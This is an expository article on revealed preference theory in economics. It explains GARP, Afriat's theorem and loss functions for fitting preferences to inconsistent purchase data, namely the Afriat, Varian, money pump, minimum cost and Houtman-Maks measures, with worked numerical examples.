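# Estimating preferences from inconsistent choices: the Afriat, Varian, Houtman-Maks, Swaps and least-squares losses

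## Choice data, consistency, and what it means to fit a preference

Revealed preference theory infers what people prefer from what they choose. Paul Samuelson started it in 1938 from the observation that a consumer who buys one basket of goods when another cost no more has given some evidence of liking the first at least as well. If a person's purchases are consistent with one another, an analyst can construct a preference that explains all of them. Purchases are often inconsistent, but the analyst may still want the preference that best explains them, perhaps to predict what the person will buy next or to judge which of two policies would leave the person better off. Finding that preference requires a rule for scoring how badly a candidate preference explains the data. Economists use several such rules, which can yield different preferences from the same purchases.

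### What a purchase reveals

The standard data are a *purchase dataset*, a finite list of observations that each describe one shopping trip. Observation t records the prices pₜ that the consumer faced and the bundle qₜ that the consumer bought, each written as a list with one entry per good. Prices are positive, and quantities can be any non-negative numbers, including fractions. The amount spent, pₜ·qₜ, is the sum over all goods of price times quantity. The analyst assumes that the consumer could instead have bought any bundle costing no more than this amount at prices pₜ.

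A utility function gives every possible bundle a number, with higher numbers for better bundles. It *rationalises* a dataset if, at each observation, the chosen bundle scores at least as high as every bundle the consumer could afford. This condition alone doesn't rule out any dataset. A constant utility function always satisfies it, because a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles might buy any of them (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Economists therefore usually admit only *well-behaved* utility functions, which are continuous (they have no jumps) and rise when any quantity rises.

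With that restriction, a purchase gives information about preferences. If a bundle y would have cost no more than qₜ at the prices of observation t, then qₜ is *revealed preferred* to y, and any utility function that rationalises the data must give qₜ at least as much utility as y. If y would have cost strictly less, then qₜ is *strictly revealed preferred* to y and must have strictly higher utility. This is because the consumer could have afforded a bundle with slightly more of every good than y, which would have been better than y, but still chose qₜ.

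Two purchases are enough to produce a conflict. The example below, with two goods, will serve for every loss function in turn.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Amount spent | Cost of the other bundle at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4.5, 3) | 12 | 9 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 5) | 12 | 10.5 |

On each trip the consumer had 12 to spend. On the first, they bought (4.5, 3) when (2, 5) would have cost 2×2 + 1×5 = 9, so (4.5, 3) is strictly revealed preferred to (2, 5). On the second, they bought (2, 5) when (4.5, 3) would have cost 1×4.5 + 2×3 = 10.5, so (2, 5) is strictly revealed preferred to (4.5, 3). The consumer could also have afforded (3, 6) on the first trip, which has more of both goods than (2, 5), and (5, 3.5) on the second, which has more of both goods than (4.5, 3). No well-behaved utility function can rationalise both purchases, because it would have to rank (4.5, 3) both above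 and below (2, 5).

### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Conflicts can also run through longer chains. Suppose a consumer buys one unit of good 1 at prices (2, 1, 3), one unit of good 2 at prices (3, 2, 1) and one unit of good 3 at prices (1, 3, 2), spending 2 each time. Good 2 was cheaper than good 1 on the first trip, good 3 was cheaper than good 2 on the second, and good 1 was cheaper than good 3 on the third. Together, the purchases therefore imply that the consumer prefers good 1 to good 2, good 2 to good 3, and good 3 to good 1. No two of them contradict each other, because the remaining good cost 3 on each trip, more than the consumer spent.

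A dataset satisfies the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, if it contains no sequence of chosen bundles in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. A cycle with no strict preferences is allowed, since a consumer who is indifferent between the bundles could produce it. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) traces GARP back to Samuelson's axiom, which covered only pairs of bundles. Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to chains in 1950, Sydney Afriat relaxed it slightly for finite data, and Hal Varian gave it its present name in 1982.

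A GARP violation is a *strong cycle* if every link is strict, as in both examples so far, and a *weak cycle* if at least one link is not. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a case that differs from the two-purchase example only in the first bundle, which is (4, 4) instead of (4.5, 3). This bundle also costs 12 at prices (2, 1), where (2, 5) costs 9, so the first link is still strict. But at prices (1, 2) both bundles cost 12, so the second purchase reveals only that (2, 5) is at least as good as (4, 4).

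That utility maximisers satisfy GARP is close to obvious. The surprising part is the converse, which goes back to Afriat, in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper of 1964 that appeared in a journal in 1967. In the form that Dziewulski and colleagues give, Afriat's theorem says that the following four statements about a purchase dataset are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference rationalises the data. (Locally non-satiated means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is a better one.)
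2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and strictly positive numbers λₜ, one of each per observation, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ) for every pair of observations s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the data.

If a utility function rationalises the data, the data satisfy GARP. Each revealed preference means that the chosen bundle has at least as much utility as the other, and each strict one means that it has more. A cycle with a strict link would therefore give its first bundle more utility than itself, which is impossible.

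The other direction relies on the inequalities in the third statement. Demuynck and Hjertstrand read uₜ as the utility of the bundle bought at t, and λₜ as the utility of one extra unit of money there. The following argument shows why GARP guarantees that such numbers exist, leaving ties aside for simplicity. Because GARP rules out cycles, the analyst can order the chosen bundles from best to worst so that no bundle is revealed preferred to one above it. Working down the list, the analyst gives each new bundle a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities that come from the bundles above it. At the prices where the new bundle was bought, every bundle above it must have cost more, since otherwise the new bundle would be revealed preferred to it. A large enough λₜ therefore satisfies the inequalities in the opposite direction.

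Once the numbers are in hand, the utility function is

U(x) = the smallest, over all observations t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − qₜ).

If a bundle x is affordable at t, then pₜ·(x − qₜ) is zero or negative, so the utility of x is at most uₜ. The inequalities ensure that qₜ has utility exactly uₜ, so no affordable bundle has higher utility than the one the consumer bought.

Suppose the first purchase in the running example is instead (3, 6), which also costs 12 at prices (2, 1) but costs 15 at prices (1, 2). GARP now holds, and u₁ = 3, u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy the inequalities. The constructed utility of a bundle (a, b) is the smaller of 2a + b − 9 and a + 2b − 12, which gives (3, 6) a utility of 3 and (2, 5) a utility of 0. With the original purchases, the inequalities have no solution. They require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −1.5λ₂, and adding these gives 0 ≤ −3λ₁ − 1.5λ₂, which is impossible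 when both multipliers are positive.

The test takes little computation, because the inequalities form a linear programme and fast algorithms can also search for cycles directly. But passing the test does not identify the consumer's preference, because many utility functions that rank bundles differently can rationalise the same finite dataset. Afriat's construction always returns a concave function, roughly one in which mixtures are at least as good as extremes. A person whose real tastes favour extremes can pass GARP, and the constructed function will then misrank some bundles that the person was never observed choosing.

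### How often people fail the test

Violations of GARP are common. In an experiment that Syngjoo Choi and colleagues published in 2007, each subject divided a budget between two assets 50 times at varying prices, and each asset paid out in only one of two possible states. *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, by Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), reports that 35 of the 47 subjects in the treatment with equally likely states violated GARP. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum examined the supermarket food purchases of 494 households in a Midwestern American city from 1991 to 1993 and found that 396 violated GARP at least once.

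These rates depend as much on the test as on the people. If everything affordable under one budget is also affordable under a larger one, purchases that use up the two budgets cannot contradict each other. Contradictions can arise only when budgets cross, and more observations create more opportunities for them. In an early experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, with moderate price variation, the great majority of subjects passed. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2014) note in an earlier draft of their paper that about three quarters failed in several later experiments with much wider variation, but that most of the violators were very nearly consistent by the usual measures. Simply labeling people "inconsistent" therefore does not distinguish someone who made one slip in 50 choices from someone who chose at random.

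### Loss functions, minimisers and inconsistency indices

When no well-behaved utility function rationalises the data, every candidate utility function treats at least one purchase as a mistake. In the two-purchase example, a candidate that ranks (2, 5) at least as high as (4.5, 3) makes the first purchase a mistake, because the consumer spent 12 when 9 would have bought something as good. A candidate that ranks (4.5, 3) higher makes the second purchase a mistake, because the consumer could have saved at least 1.5. Choosing between the candidates requires deciding how heavily to penalise each mistake.

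A *loss function* makes that decision explicit. It takes a utility function U and a dataset D and returns a nonnegative number Q(U; D), which is zero if U rationalises D. Larger numbers mean a worse explanation. The definition leaves open how to measure the size of a mistake and how to combine mistakes from different observations. The five losses in common use, Afriat, Varian, Houtman-Maks, Swaps and least squares, differ in these respects.

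Given a loss function and a set of admitted utility functions, the *inconsistency index* of a dataset is

τ(D) = inf Q(U; D), taken over all admitted U.

The symbol "inf" stands for infimum, the largest number that no admitted utility function's loss falls below. A *minimiser* is an admitted utility function whose loss equals the infimum. A set of numbers need not contain its infimum. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have infimum zero, though none of them is zero. Similarly, a sequence of utility functions can bring the loss ever closer to the index without any admitted function reaching it, in which case the dataset has an index but no minimiser.

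The index also depends on which utility functions the analyst allows. Widening the set can only lower the index or leave it unchanged. A positive index reflects inconsistency in the choices if the set includes all well-behaved functions. If the analyst allows only a narrow family, some of the loss may arise because the family is too restrictive to describe the person's preferences, even when the choices are perfectly consistent.

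The lowest value of the loss measures how inconsistent the data are, and the function that attains it, if there is one, is the preference that fits them best. Ordinary regression similarly yields the fitted coefficients and the size of the residuals from one calculation. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester observe that economists had treated the severity of inconsistency and the welfare of inconsistent people as separate problems, and they propose the Swaps loss to address both with a single calculation. They use menus drawn from a finite list of alternatives instead of budgets, and strict rankings of that list instead of utility functions, but the minimum loss and the ranking that attains it are interpreted in the same way.

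### Scores that do not select a preference

Some measures of inconsistency answer only the first question. The crudest counts violations, such as pairs of observations that contradict each other. The two-purchase example contains one such pair. A count ignores how much was at stake in each conflict, and it depends heavily on which menus happened to come up. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example with three alternatives in which a person almost always chooses consistently, preferring the first to the second and the second to the third. Suppose 70% of these consistent observations offer only the first two alternatives, while the full menu and each of the other two pairs account for 10% apiece. If the person then makes one rare lapse on the full menu, choosing the worst alternative contradicts 30% of the other observations, but choosing the second best contradicts 80%, so the count treats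 the milder lapse as more serious.

The *money pump index* of Echenique and colleagues measures each conflict by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a trader knows in advance what the consumer in the running example will buy. The trader buys (2, 5) at prices (2, 1) for 9 and (4.5, 3) at prices (1, 2) for 10.5, then sells each bundle to the consumer for 12 on the trip when the consumer wants it. The trader spends 19.5 and receives 24, making a profit of 4.5. The index is this profit as a share of the consumer's spending over the cycle, here 4.5/24, or 18.75%. In general, for a violating cycle of bundles q₁, …, qₙ bought at prices p₁, …, pₙ, with qₙ₊₁ = q₁, the index is the sum of pₖ·(qₖ − qₖ₊₁) divided by the sum of pₖ·qₖ.

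For a household with many violating cycles, Echenique and colleagues took the mean or median score across those cycles. In the supermarket data, these household scores centred on about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 in an average month. Echenique and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational and that errors in the recorded prices produced the violations, although their test rejects too rarely because it uses an upper bound on the effect of such errors. With 26 observations per household, there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles, and Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues showed in a comment on the paper that computing the mean or median is hard in general.

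This calculation does not use a candidate utility function. With the index, the researchers found more severe violations among poorer, older and less educated households, but the index does not show whether the consumer in the example is better off with (4.5, 3) or (2, 5).

A later variant does connect the money pump to preferences. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, consider the most a trader could extract from the whole dataset by reassigning bundles to trips in any order, whether or not the choices violate GARP. They prove that this total equals the lowest value of a loss based on a consumer who maximises utility minus expenditure, with utility measured in money. The loss adds up how far each purchase falls short of that maximum.

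In the running example the total is again 4.5. One minimiser assigns each bundle (a, b) the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b, so it values (4.5, 3) at 10.5 and (2, 5) at 9. By this function the consumer wasted 1.5 on the first trip and 3 on the second. Another minimiser assigns the smaller of 2a + b + 3 and a + 2b, so it values (4.5, 3) at 10.5 and (2, 5) at 12. By this function the consumer wasted all 4.5 on the first trip. The two minimisers therefore rank the bundles in opposite orders.

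## Shrinking the budget: the Afriat and Varian losses

A consumer who spends 12 when something better was available for 11.90 has made a smaller mistake than one who spends 12 when something better was available for 6. The Afriat and Varian losses measure mistakes as shares of the money spent. Both use a weaker form of rationalisation, in which a utility function U rationalises a dataset *at efficiency e*, where e lies between 0 and 1, if the bundle chosen at each observation has at least as much utility as every bundle costing no more than e times the amount spent there. Efficiency 1 gives ordinary rationalisation. At efficiency 0.9, the chosen bundle need only be as good as the bundles that cost at least 10% less, so U may rank it below some that cost nearly as much.

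### One efficiency level for all purchases

Afriat (1973), in *On a system of inequalities in demand analysis*, proposed a single efficiency level for the whole dataset. The *Afriat loss* of a utility function is

A(U; D) = 1 − sup {e : U rationalises D at efficiency e}.

The symbol "sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that no such e exceeds. The Afriat index is the infimum of this loss over all well-behaved utility functions.

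In the running example, take again the function that assigns each bundle (a, b) the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b, so that (4.5, 3) has a utility of 10.5 and (2, 5) a utility of 9. At either set of prices, the most utility that a budget of m can buy is m. The first purchase is therefore as good as anything a budget of 10.5 can buy, and the second is as good as anything a budget of 9 can buy. These budgets are 0.875 and 0.75 of the amounts spent. The same e must work for both purchases, so e is 0.75 and the loss is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

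Other utility functions do better. An analyst can find out how much better without trying them one by one, by using an efficiency-adjusted version of GARP. At efficiency e, qₜ counts as revealed preferred to qₛ only if the cost ratio, pₜ·qₛ divided by pₜ·qₜ, is at most e, and as strictly revealed preferred only if the ratio is below e. The data satisfy *GARP at efficiency e* if the remaining comparisons contain no cycle with a strict link. Lowering e can only remove comparisons, and at e = 0 none are left, so every dataset passes at some level.

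In the example, the cost ratios are 9/12 = 0.75 on the first trip and 10.5/12 = 0.875 on the second. If e is above 0.875, both comparisons hold and contradict each other. Once e falls below 0.875, (2, 5) is no longer ranked above (4.5, 3), but (4.5, 3) is still ranked above (2, 5) until e falls below 0.75. The highest efficiency that restores consistency is therefore 0.875, approached from below, and the Afriat index is 1 − 0.875 = 0.125. This smallest adjustment keeps (4.5, 3) above (2, 5), so the second purchase counts as the mistake.

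That the cost ratios give the lowest value of the loss depends on an extension of Afriat's theorem. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give a short proof, which also allows each observation its own efficiency level eₜ. A well-behaved utility function rationalises the data at those levels if and only if the data satisfy GARP at those levels. The proof follows the argument for consistent data, with one change to the inequalities:

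uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ (pₜ·qₛ − eₜ pₜ·qₜ).

As before, the utility of a bundle x is the smallest value of the right-hand side over all observations t, with x in place of qₛ.

For example, with e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 0.87, the inequalities for the running example become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 0.06λ₂. The values u₁ = 3, u₂ = 0, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 50 satisfy both. The resulting utility function assigns each bundle (a, b) the smaller of 2a + b − 9 and 50(a + 2b) − 522. Its value is 3 at (4.5, 3) and 0 at (2, 5). Under this function, the first purchase is the best bundle that 12 could buy, but the second is only as good as the best bundle that 10.44 could buy. Since 10.44 is 87% of 12, the function's Afriat loss is 0.13. Setting e₂ closer to 0.875 produces functions whose loss is closer to 0.125.

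The same reasoning applies to larger datasets. A cycle breaks when e drops below the highest cost ratio in it, because the link with that ratio is the first to go. All cycles have to break, so the critical efficiency is the lowest of these highest ratios. Many papers report this number, the *critical cost efficiency index*, instead of the Afriat index, which is 1 minus it. A critical efficiency of 1 does not guarantee that the data pass GARP. In the variant of the example where the first bundle is (4, 4), the cost ratios are 0.75 and 1, so the data violate GARP, but any reduction in e removes the conflict and the Afriat index is zero.

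### A separate level for each purchase

A uniform cut applies to purchases that contradict nothing. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, proposed to choose a separate efficiency level for each observation, with all of them as close to 1 as possible. An aggregator f turns the list of levels into one number, and the *Varian loss* of a utility function is

V(U; D) = inf {f(e₁, …, e_T) : U rationalises D at efficiencies e₁, …, e_T}.

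For a given U, the best level at each observation is the money metric divided by the amount spent. By the extended theorem, the Varian index equals the lowest value of f at which the data satisfy the adjusted GARP. Varian's aggregator was the sum of the squared reductions, (1 − eₜ)². The plain sum is also common.

With two purchases the change makes little difference. Under the sum, reducing only the second budget by 12.5% gives a loss of 0.125, while reducing only the first by 25% gives a loss of 0.25. The difference is easier to see with five purchases. Suppose that purchase t consists of one unit of good t and costs 1, and that the prices are as follows.

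| Purchase | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Good 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Each purchase costs 1, so the prices of the other goods are also the cost ratios. A ratio below 1 means that the purchased bundle is revealed preferred to the other bundle. Bundles 1 and 2 are each revealed preferred to the other, with ratios of 0.90 and 0.80. So are bundles 3 and 4, with ratios of 0.95 and 0.60. Bundle 5 is revealed preferred to bundle 1 with a ratio of 0.93, but this comparison is not part of a cycle because no bundle is revealed preferred to bundle 5.

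The conflict between bundles 1 and 2 ends when e drops below 0.90, and the one between bundles 3 and 4 ends when e drops below 0.95. The Afriat index is therefore 0.10. If each budget has its own level, we can reduce the first budget by 10% and the third by 5%, leaving the others unchanged, so the Varian index with the sum aggregator is 0.15. Under both sets of reductions, bundle 2 ranks above bundle 1 and bundle 4 ranks above bundle 3.

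The Afriat and Varian losses differ over bundle 5. A uniform cut to just under 0.90 also removes the comparison of bundle 5 over bundle 1, although that comparison contradicts nothing. A utility function that ranks bundle 1 above bundle 5 implies that the consumer wasted at least 7% of the budget on the fifth purchase. The Afriat loss need not rise as a result, since the contradiction between bundles 1 and 2 already makes it at least 0.10. With the sum aggregator, the same ranking raises the lowest attainable Varian loss from 0.15 to 0.22. An analyst can therefore conclude that the consumer prefers bundle 5 to bundle 1 when using the Varian loss, but not when using the Afriat loss.

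### Sums, squares and maxima

The power family f = Σ (1 − eₜ)^ρ, with ρ at least 1, covers the usual aggregators, including the sum (ρ = 1) and the sum of squares (ρ = 2). As ρ grows, the largest reduction counts for more, and in the limit only the largest matters. Dividing f by the number of observations makes indices comparable between datasets of different lengths without changing which utility functions fit best.

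Halevy and colleagues allow the maximum reduction as an aggregator and prove that the Varian index then equals the Afriat index. In the example above, leaving the fifth budget untouched would not lower the loss, because any reduction of up to 10% there leaves the maximum at 0.10. Chen and colleagues require f to fall whenever any single efficiency level rises. The maximum does not meet this condition, so they treat the Afriat loss as a separate case.

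The choice of aggregator can reverse a ranking. In one example, each of three purchases is one unit and again costs 1, with price rows (1, 0.85, 0.86), (0.90, 1, 1.5) and (0.90, 1.5, 1). Bundle 1 conflicts with bundles 2 and 3. Cutting the first budget by just over 15% removes both conflicts, as does cutting the second and third budgets by just over 10% each.

| Repair | Sum | Sum of squares | Maximum | Place of bundle 1 |
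|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce budget 1 by 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.15 | Below bundles 2 and 3 |
| Reduce budgets 2 and 3 by 0.10 each | 0.20 | 0.0200 | 0.10 | Above bundles 2 and 3 |

Under the sum, the first purchase is the mistake and bundle 1 is the worst of the three. Under the sum of squares or the maximum, the consumer made two smaller mistakes and bundle 1 is the best. Within the power family, the conclusion switches at ρ ≈ 1.71. There is no neutral way to pick an aggregator, because the theory requires only that f fall as efficiency rises. The analyst has to decide whether one mistake of 15% is worse than two of 10%.

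### What a single worst violation hides

The Afriat index is set by the cycle that is hardest to break, so it can be the same for a person with one bad conflict and a person with dozens. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, raised the related complaint that one number for the whole dataset gives little idea of which purchases cause the conflicts.

His data illustrate the point. They come from 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, candy and milk over seven weeks, while the experimenters doubled or halved some of the prices. Nine patients violated GARP. One of them, subject 29, has an Afriat index of 0.19, nearly all of it due to a single week, with a reduction of 1% in one other. Subject 17 has an index of only 0.07, but needed reductions of 5%, 6% and 7% in three different weeks. By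 the Afriat index the first of these patients is far less consistent than the second. By the sum of the reductions they are almost level, at 0.20 and 0.18. (Varian found the reductions with an approximate method, so the smallest possible sums may be lower.)

*On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives a starker example with two consumers, Alice and Bob, who share the same two tastes. One taste puts 90% of spending on good 2, and the other puts 90% on good 1. Prices alternate between (1/3, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) over ten periods. Alice follows the good-2 taste for nine periods and the good-1 taste in the last, while Bob switches every period. Both have a critical efficiency of 0.8.

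The Varian loss with the sum aggregator gives Alice and Bob different values. For Alice, the smallest repair reduces the budget of her one lapse by 40%, for an index of 0.40. For Bob, it reduces five budgets by 20% each, for an index of 1.00. The two losses also imply different preferences for Alice. She bought (0.3, 0.9) five times when (1.8, 0.2), the bundle she bought in her lapse, would have cost 20% less. In the lapse itself, (0.3, 0.9) would have cost 40% less. A uniform cut removes the conflict at the smaller gap of 20%, so it discards the preference revealed by the five purchases and keeps the one revealed by the lapse, which ranks (1.8, 0.2) higher. Minimizing the sum of separate reductions keeps the preference revealed by the five purchases, which matches the taste that guided nine of her ten choices.

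Another of Echenique's examples counts against both losses. It has four goods and two purchases, one by a self that buys almost only goods 1 and 2 and the other by a self that buys almost only goods 3 and 4. As each self spends a larger share on the first good of its pair, the distance between their spending shares grows, yet the critical efficiency rises from about 0.42 to about 0.50. The consumer with less stable preferences looks more rational. Separate efficiency levels do not help, because both purchases have the same cost ratio. But the objection depends on how one measures distance. The two selves share almost no spending at any setting, so if distance is measured by overlap in spending, their tastes are equally far apart throughout.

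### Wasted money or overlooked bundles

Empirical papers often describe a consumer with a critical efficiency of 0.8 as "wasting" 20% of income. Echenique objects that waste implies the consumer could have reached the same welfare with less money, but the data rule out every utility function that might define that welfare. Measuring waste by the cost of the observed bundles need not give 20% either. In his example of two purchases with a critical efficiency of 0.8, the consumer could have had the same two bundles for 35% less by buying each on the other occasion. This saving is the money pump index, which was 18.75% in the running example, where the Afriat index was 12.5%.

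Polisson and Quah offer a more careful version of the waste reading, which Echenique accepts as the closest link between the index and wasted income. They say that a utility function *cost-rationalises* the data at efficiency e if no bundle at least as good as the chosen one would have cost less than e times the amount spent. They prove that, for well-behaved functions, this is equivalent to rationalising the data at efficiency e. Suppose the critical efficiency is 0.9. Then, for any margin above 10%, there is a well-behaved function under which the consumer could not have saved more than that margin on any purchase without becoming worse off. Under every well-behaved function, there is also at least one purchase on which the consumer could have saved 10%, or as close to 10% as one likes, without becoming worse off.

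The saving applies to each purchase separately, and perhaps to only one of them. In the running example, the functions with loss near 0.125 imply a waste of about 1.5 on the second trip and none on the first, which is 12.5% of the second budget but 6.25% of the 24 spent in total. In the five-purchase example, the Afriat index is 10% but the separate reductions add up to 3% of total spending, so saying that the consumer wastes 10% of income would overstate the waste by a factor of about three.

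Polisson and Quah explain why they leave out savings from moving purchases between periods. Suppose a household buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). Swapping the bundles would have reduced its total spending from 10 to 8, yet its choices satisfy GARP. The period with higher prices may have been a holiday, when the household wanted to eat well. Cost efficiency measures only how cheaply the household reached each period's level of utility. Polisson and Quah argue that this is a natural requirement for supermarket data in particular, where the researcher sees only part of what a household buys, because money saved on food can be spent on other things.

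Chen and colleagues describe an interpretation in which the consumer overlooks bundles instead of overpaying. Suppose that on each trip the consumer picks the best bundle from a consideration set, a subset of the affordable bundles. Suppose also that each set consists of the bundle bought and every bundle costing at most e times the amount spent, and that the penalty for such sets is 1 − e. The Afriat loss is then the smallest penalty with which U can explain the data. In this interpretation, the consumer in the running example never thought of (4.5, 3) on the second trip, because it would have cost 10.5 and they considered only cheaper bundles.

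Both readings give the same numbers and imply that the second purchase was the mistake. But these sets are an odd description of attention, because they include every cheap bundle and omit every expensive one except the bundle bought. A shopper who simply failed to notice some products would miss cheap ones too. In a psychologically more plausible model that Paweł Dziewulski published in 2020, the consumer cannot reliably tell similar bundles apart. Varian's own account in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* is more about the analyst's caution than the consumer's mind. With eₜ = 0.9, the consumer has a "margin of error" of 10%, so a bundle that would have cost 5% less is too close in price to count as rejected.

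### How low is too low?

Many researchers who sort people into rational and irrational use a critical efficiency of 0.95 as the threshold, though this choice has little basis. Varian suggested 95% in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* "perhaps for sentimental reasons", meaning economists' attachment to the 5% level in significance tests. But that level is unrelated to the threshold, because it is the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, while 1 − e is a share of a budget. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian said that what counts as small depends on the problem, but called 5% probably a reasonable choice. He also argued that economists should care whether a departure from optimal choice is large in economic terms, which a significance test does not reveal.

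The result also depends on whether an analyst applies the threshold to choices or to people. Of the hospital patients' 266 weekly choices, only 14 needed any budget reduction in Varian's calculation, and only 5 needed more than 5%. About 98% of the choices therefore meet the threshold, but 4 of the 38 patients fail it, because a patient fails if even one week needs a reduction of more than 5%.

A common way to interpret the number is to compare it with the scores of people who choose at random on the same budgets. The two budgets of the running example show why this is needed. Suppose someone picks a point on each budget line at random, with all points equally likely. The lines cross at (4, 4), and GARP fails only if the first bundle contains more than 4 units of good 1 and the second contains more than 4 units of good 2. Each of these has a probability of one third, so only one random chooser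 in nine violates GARP, and about 91% have a critical efficiency of 0.95 or more. Reaching 0.95 on these budgets is therefore little evidence of rationality. The consumer in the example, with a critical efficiency of 0.875, has done worse than most random choosers, only 1 in 16 of whom score that low or lower. On 50 crossing budgets, where violations come more easily, the same score would mean something quite different.

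A benchmark of this kind calibrates the budgets against one specific alternative to rational choice. Echenique shows that it can miss differences that matter for other alternatives. In his example with three goods, a consumer with an income of 1 devotes 98% of spending to good 2 on the first occasion and 98% to good 3 on the second. If prices go from (1, 1, 0.1) to (1, 0.1, 1), the critical efficiency is about 0.2. If they go from (1, 1, 0.1) to (0.1, 1, 1), there is no violation. The two pairs of budgets are the same except for the labels on the goods, so random choosers score equally on both, even though only the first pair reveals this change of taste.

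In 2020, Laurens Cherchye and colleagues proposed a permutation test that reverses the usual burden of proof. It takes random behaviour as the null hypothesis and uses the critical efficiency as evidence for utility maximisation. This gives the score a statistical meaning that a fixed threshold lacks, but rejecting randomness falls far short of showing that a person has one stable preference.

Many studies skip the threshold and relate the score itself to income, education or other characteristics. Allen and Rehbeck (2019), in *Measuring Rationality*, found that such correlations can change sign when departures from rationality are measured in dollars instead of percentages, though the problem was less severe in experimental data. A wealthy household may waste a smaller share of its spending than a poor one and still waste more money. A ranking of households by their Afriat index therefore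 depends partly on the choice of units, as well as on the choice of aggregator.

### Removing one comparison at a time

A reduced budget removes every comparison whose cost ratio lies above the new level, even if removing it isn't needed to eliminate cycles. Dean and Martin (2016), in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed a closely related loss that removes comparisons individually. The penalty for removing the comparison of qₜ over qₛ is the money the consumer would have saved by buying qₛ, pₜ·(qₜ − qₛ), divided by total spending in the dataset. Their *minimum cost index* is the smallest total penalty for removals that leave no cycles, so it rises with both the number and severity of conflicts.

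In the running example, the cheapest comparison to remove is again (2, 5) over (4.5, 3), which gives an index of 1.5/24, or 0.0625. For the five purchases, removing the comparisons of bundle 1 over bundle 2 and bundle 3 over bundle 4 costs 0.15 out of 5, which gives an index of 0.03. Both figures equal the Varian index with the mean as aggregator, because each consumer spends the same amount on every purchase and no reduced budget removes more than one comparison.

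The Varian index with the mean and the minimum cost index give different results in the three-purchase example. Reducing the first budget by 15% removes the comparison of bundle 1 over bundle 2, which has a ratio of 0.85, and also the comparison of bundle 1 over bundle 3, which has a ratio of 0.86. The Varian index counts this reduction once, so with the mean it is 0.15/3, or 0.05. The minimum cost index would count the two removals separately, as 0.15 and 0.14. Dropping the two opposing comparisons adds less, at 0.10 each, so the minimum cost index is 0.20/3, or about 0.067. The comparisons it keeps rank bundle 1 highest, while the Varian repair ranks it lowest.

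Halevy and colleagues, who use a dataset of this shape to compare the measures, see a drawback in the minimum cost index for estimating preferences. The Varian index uses an efficiency level for each observation. Any utility function implies such levels, so the same loss can score every candidate function, and the Varian index is its lowest value. The minimum cost index is defined on pairs of purchases instead, and they think it is unclear whether it has a matching loss that would let an analyst split a utility function's poor fit into the consumer's inconsistency and the function's misspecification.

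## Discarding observations: the Houtman-Maks loss

The Afriat and Varian losses shrink the budget of a conflicting purchase and keep whatever the smaller budget still reveals. A blunter method keeps or discards each purchase whole. The *Houtman-Maks loss* of a utility function U is the number of observations that U fails to rationalise:

H(U; D) = the number of observations t at which some bundle x with pₜ·x ≤ pₜ·qₜ has U(x) > U(qₜ).

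The Houtman-Maks index is the lowest value of this loss over all well-behaved utility functions. It equals the smallest number of observations that must be removed for the rest to satisfy GARP. If a well-behaved function U fails to rationalise k observations, it rationalises all the others, so those satisfy GARP and that smallest number is at most k. Conversely, if the data satisfy GARP after k observations are removed, then by Afriat's theorem some well-behaved function rationalises the rest, and its loss is at most k.

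Halevy and colleagues derive the Houtman-Maks index from Varian's by allowing only two efficiency levels, 0 and 1. A purchase keeps all its comparisons at efficiency 1 and loses them all at efficiency 0, since every other bundle costs more than zero. With the sum as aggregator, the index is the number of purchases assigned efficiency 0. They call the corresponding loss the *binary incompatibility index* and prove that its infimum over utility functions equals the Houtman-Maks index.

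Empirical papers often report the share of choices kept instead of the number discarded. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), for example, a score of 0.941 means that the largest consistent subset contains 94.1% of the choices.

### Ties between repairs

In the running example the index is 1, and removing either purchase restores consistency. The utility function 2a + b rationalises the first purchase, since it gives (4.5, 3) a utility of 12 and no bundle within that budget has a higher utility. It gives (2, 5) a utility of only 9. The function a + 2b rationalises the second purchase, giving (2, 5) a utility of 12 and (4.5, 3) a utility of 10.5. No well-behaved function rationalises both purchases, so both functions minimise the loss, even though they rank the two bundles in opposite orders.

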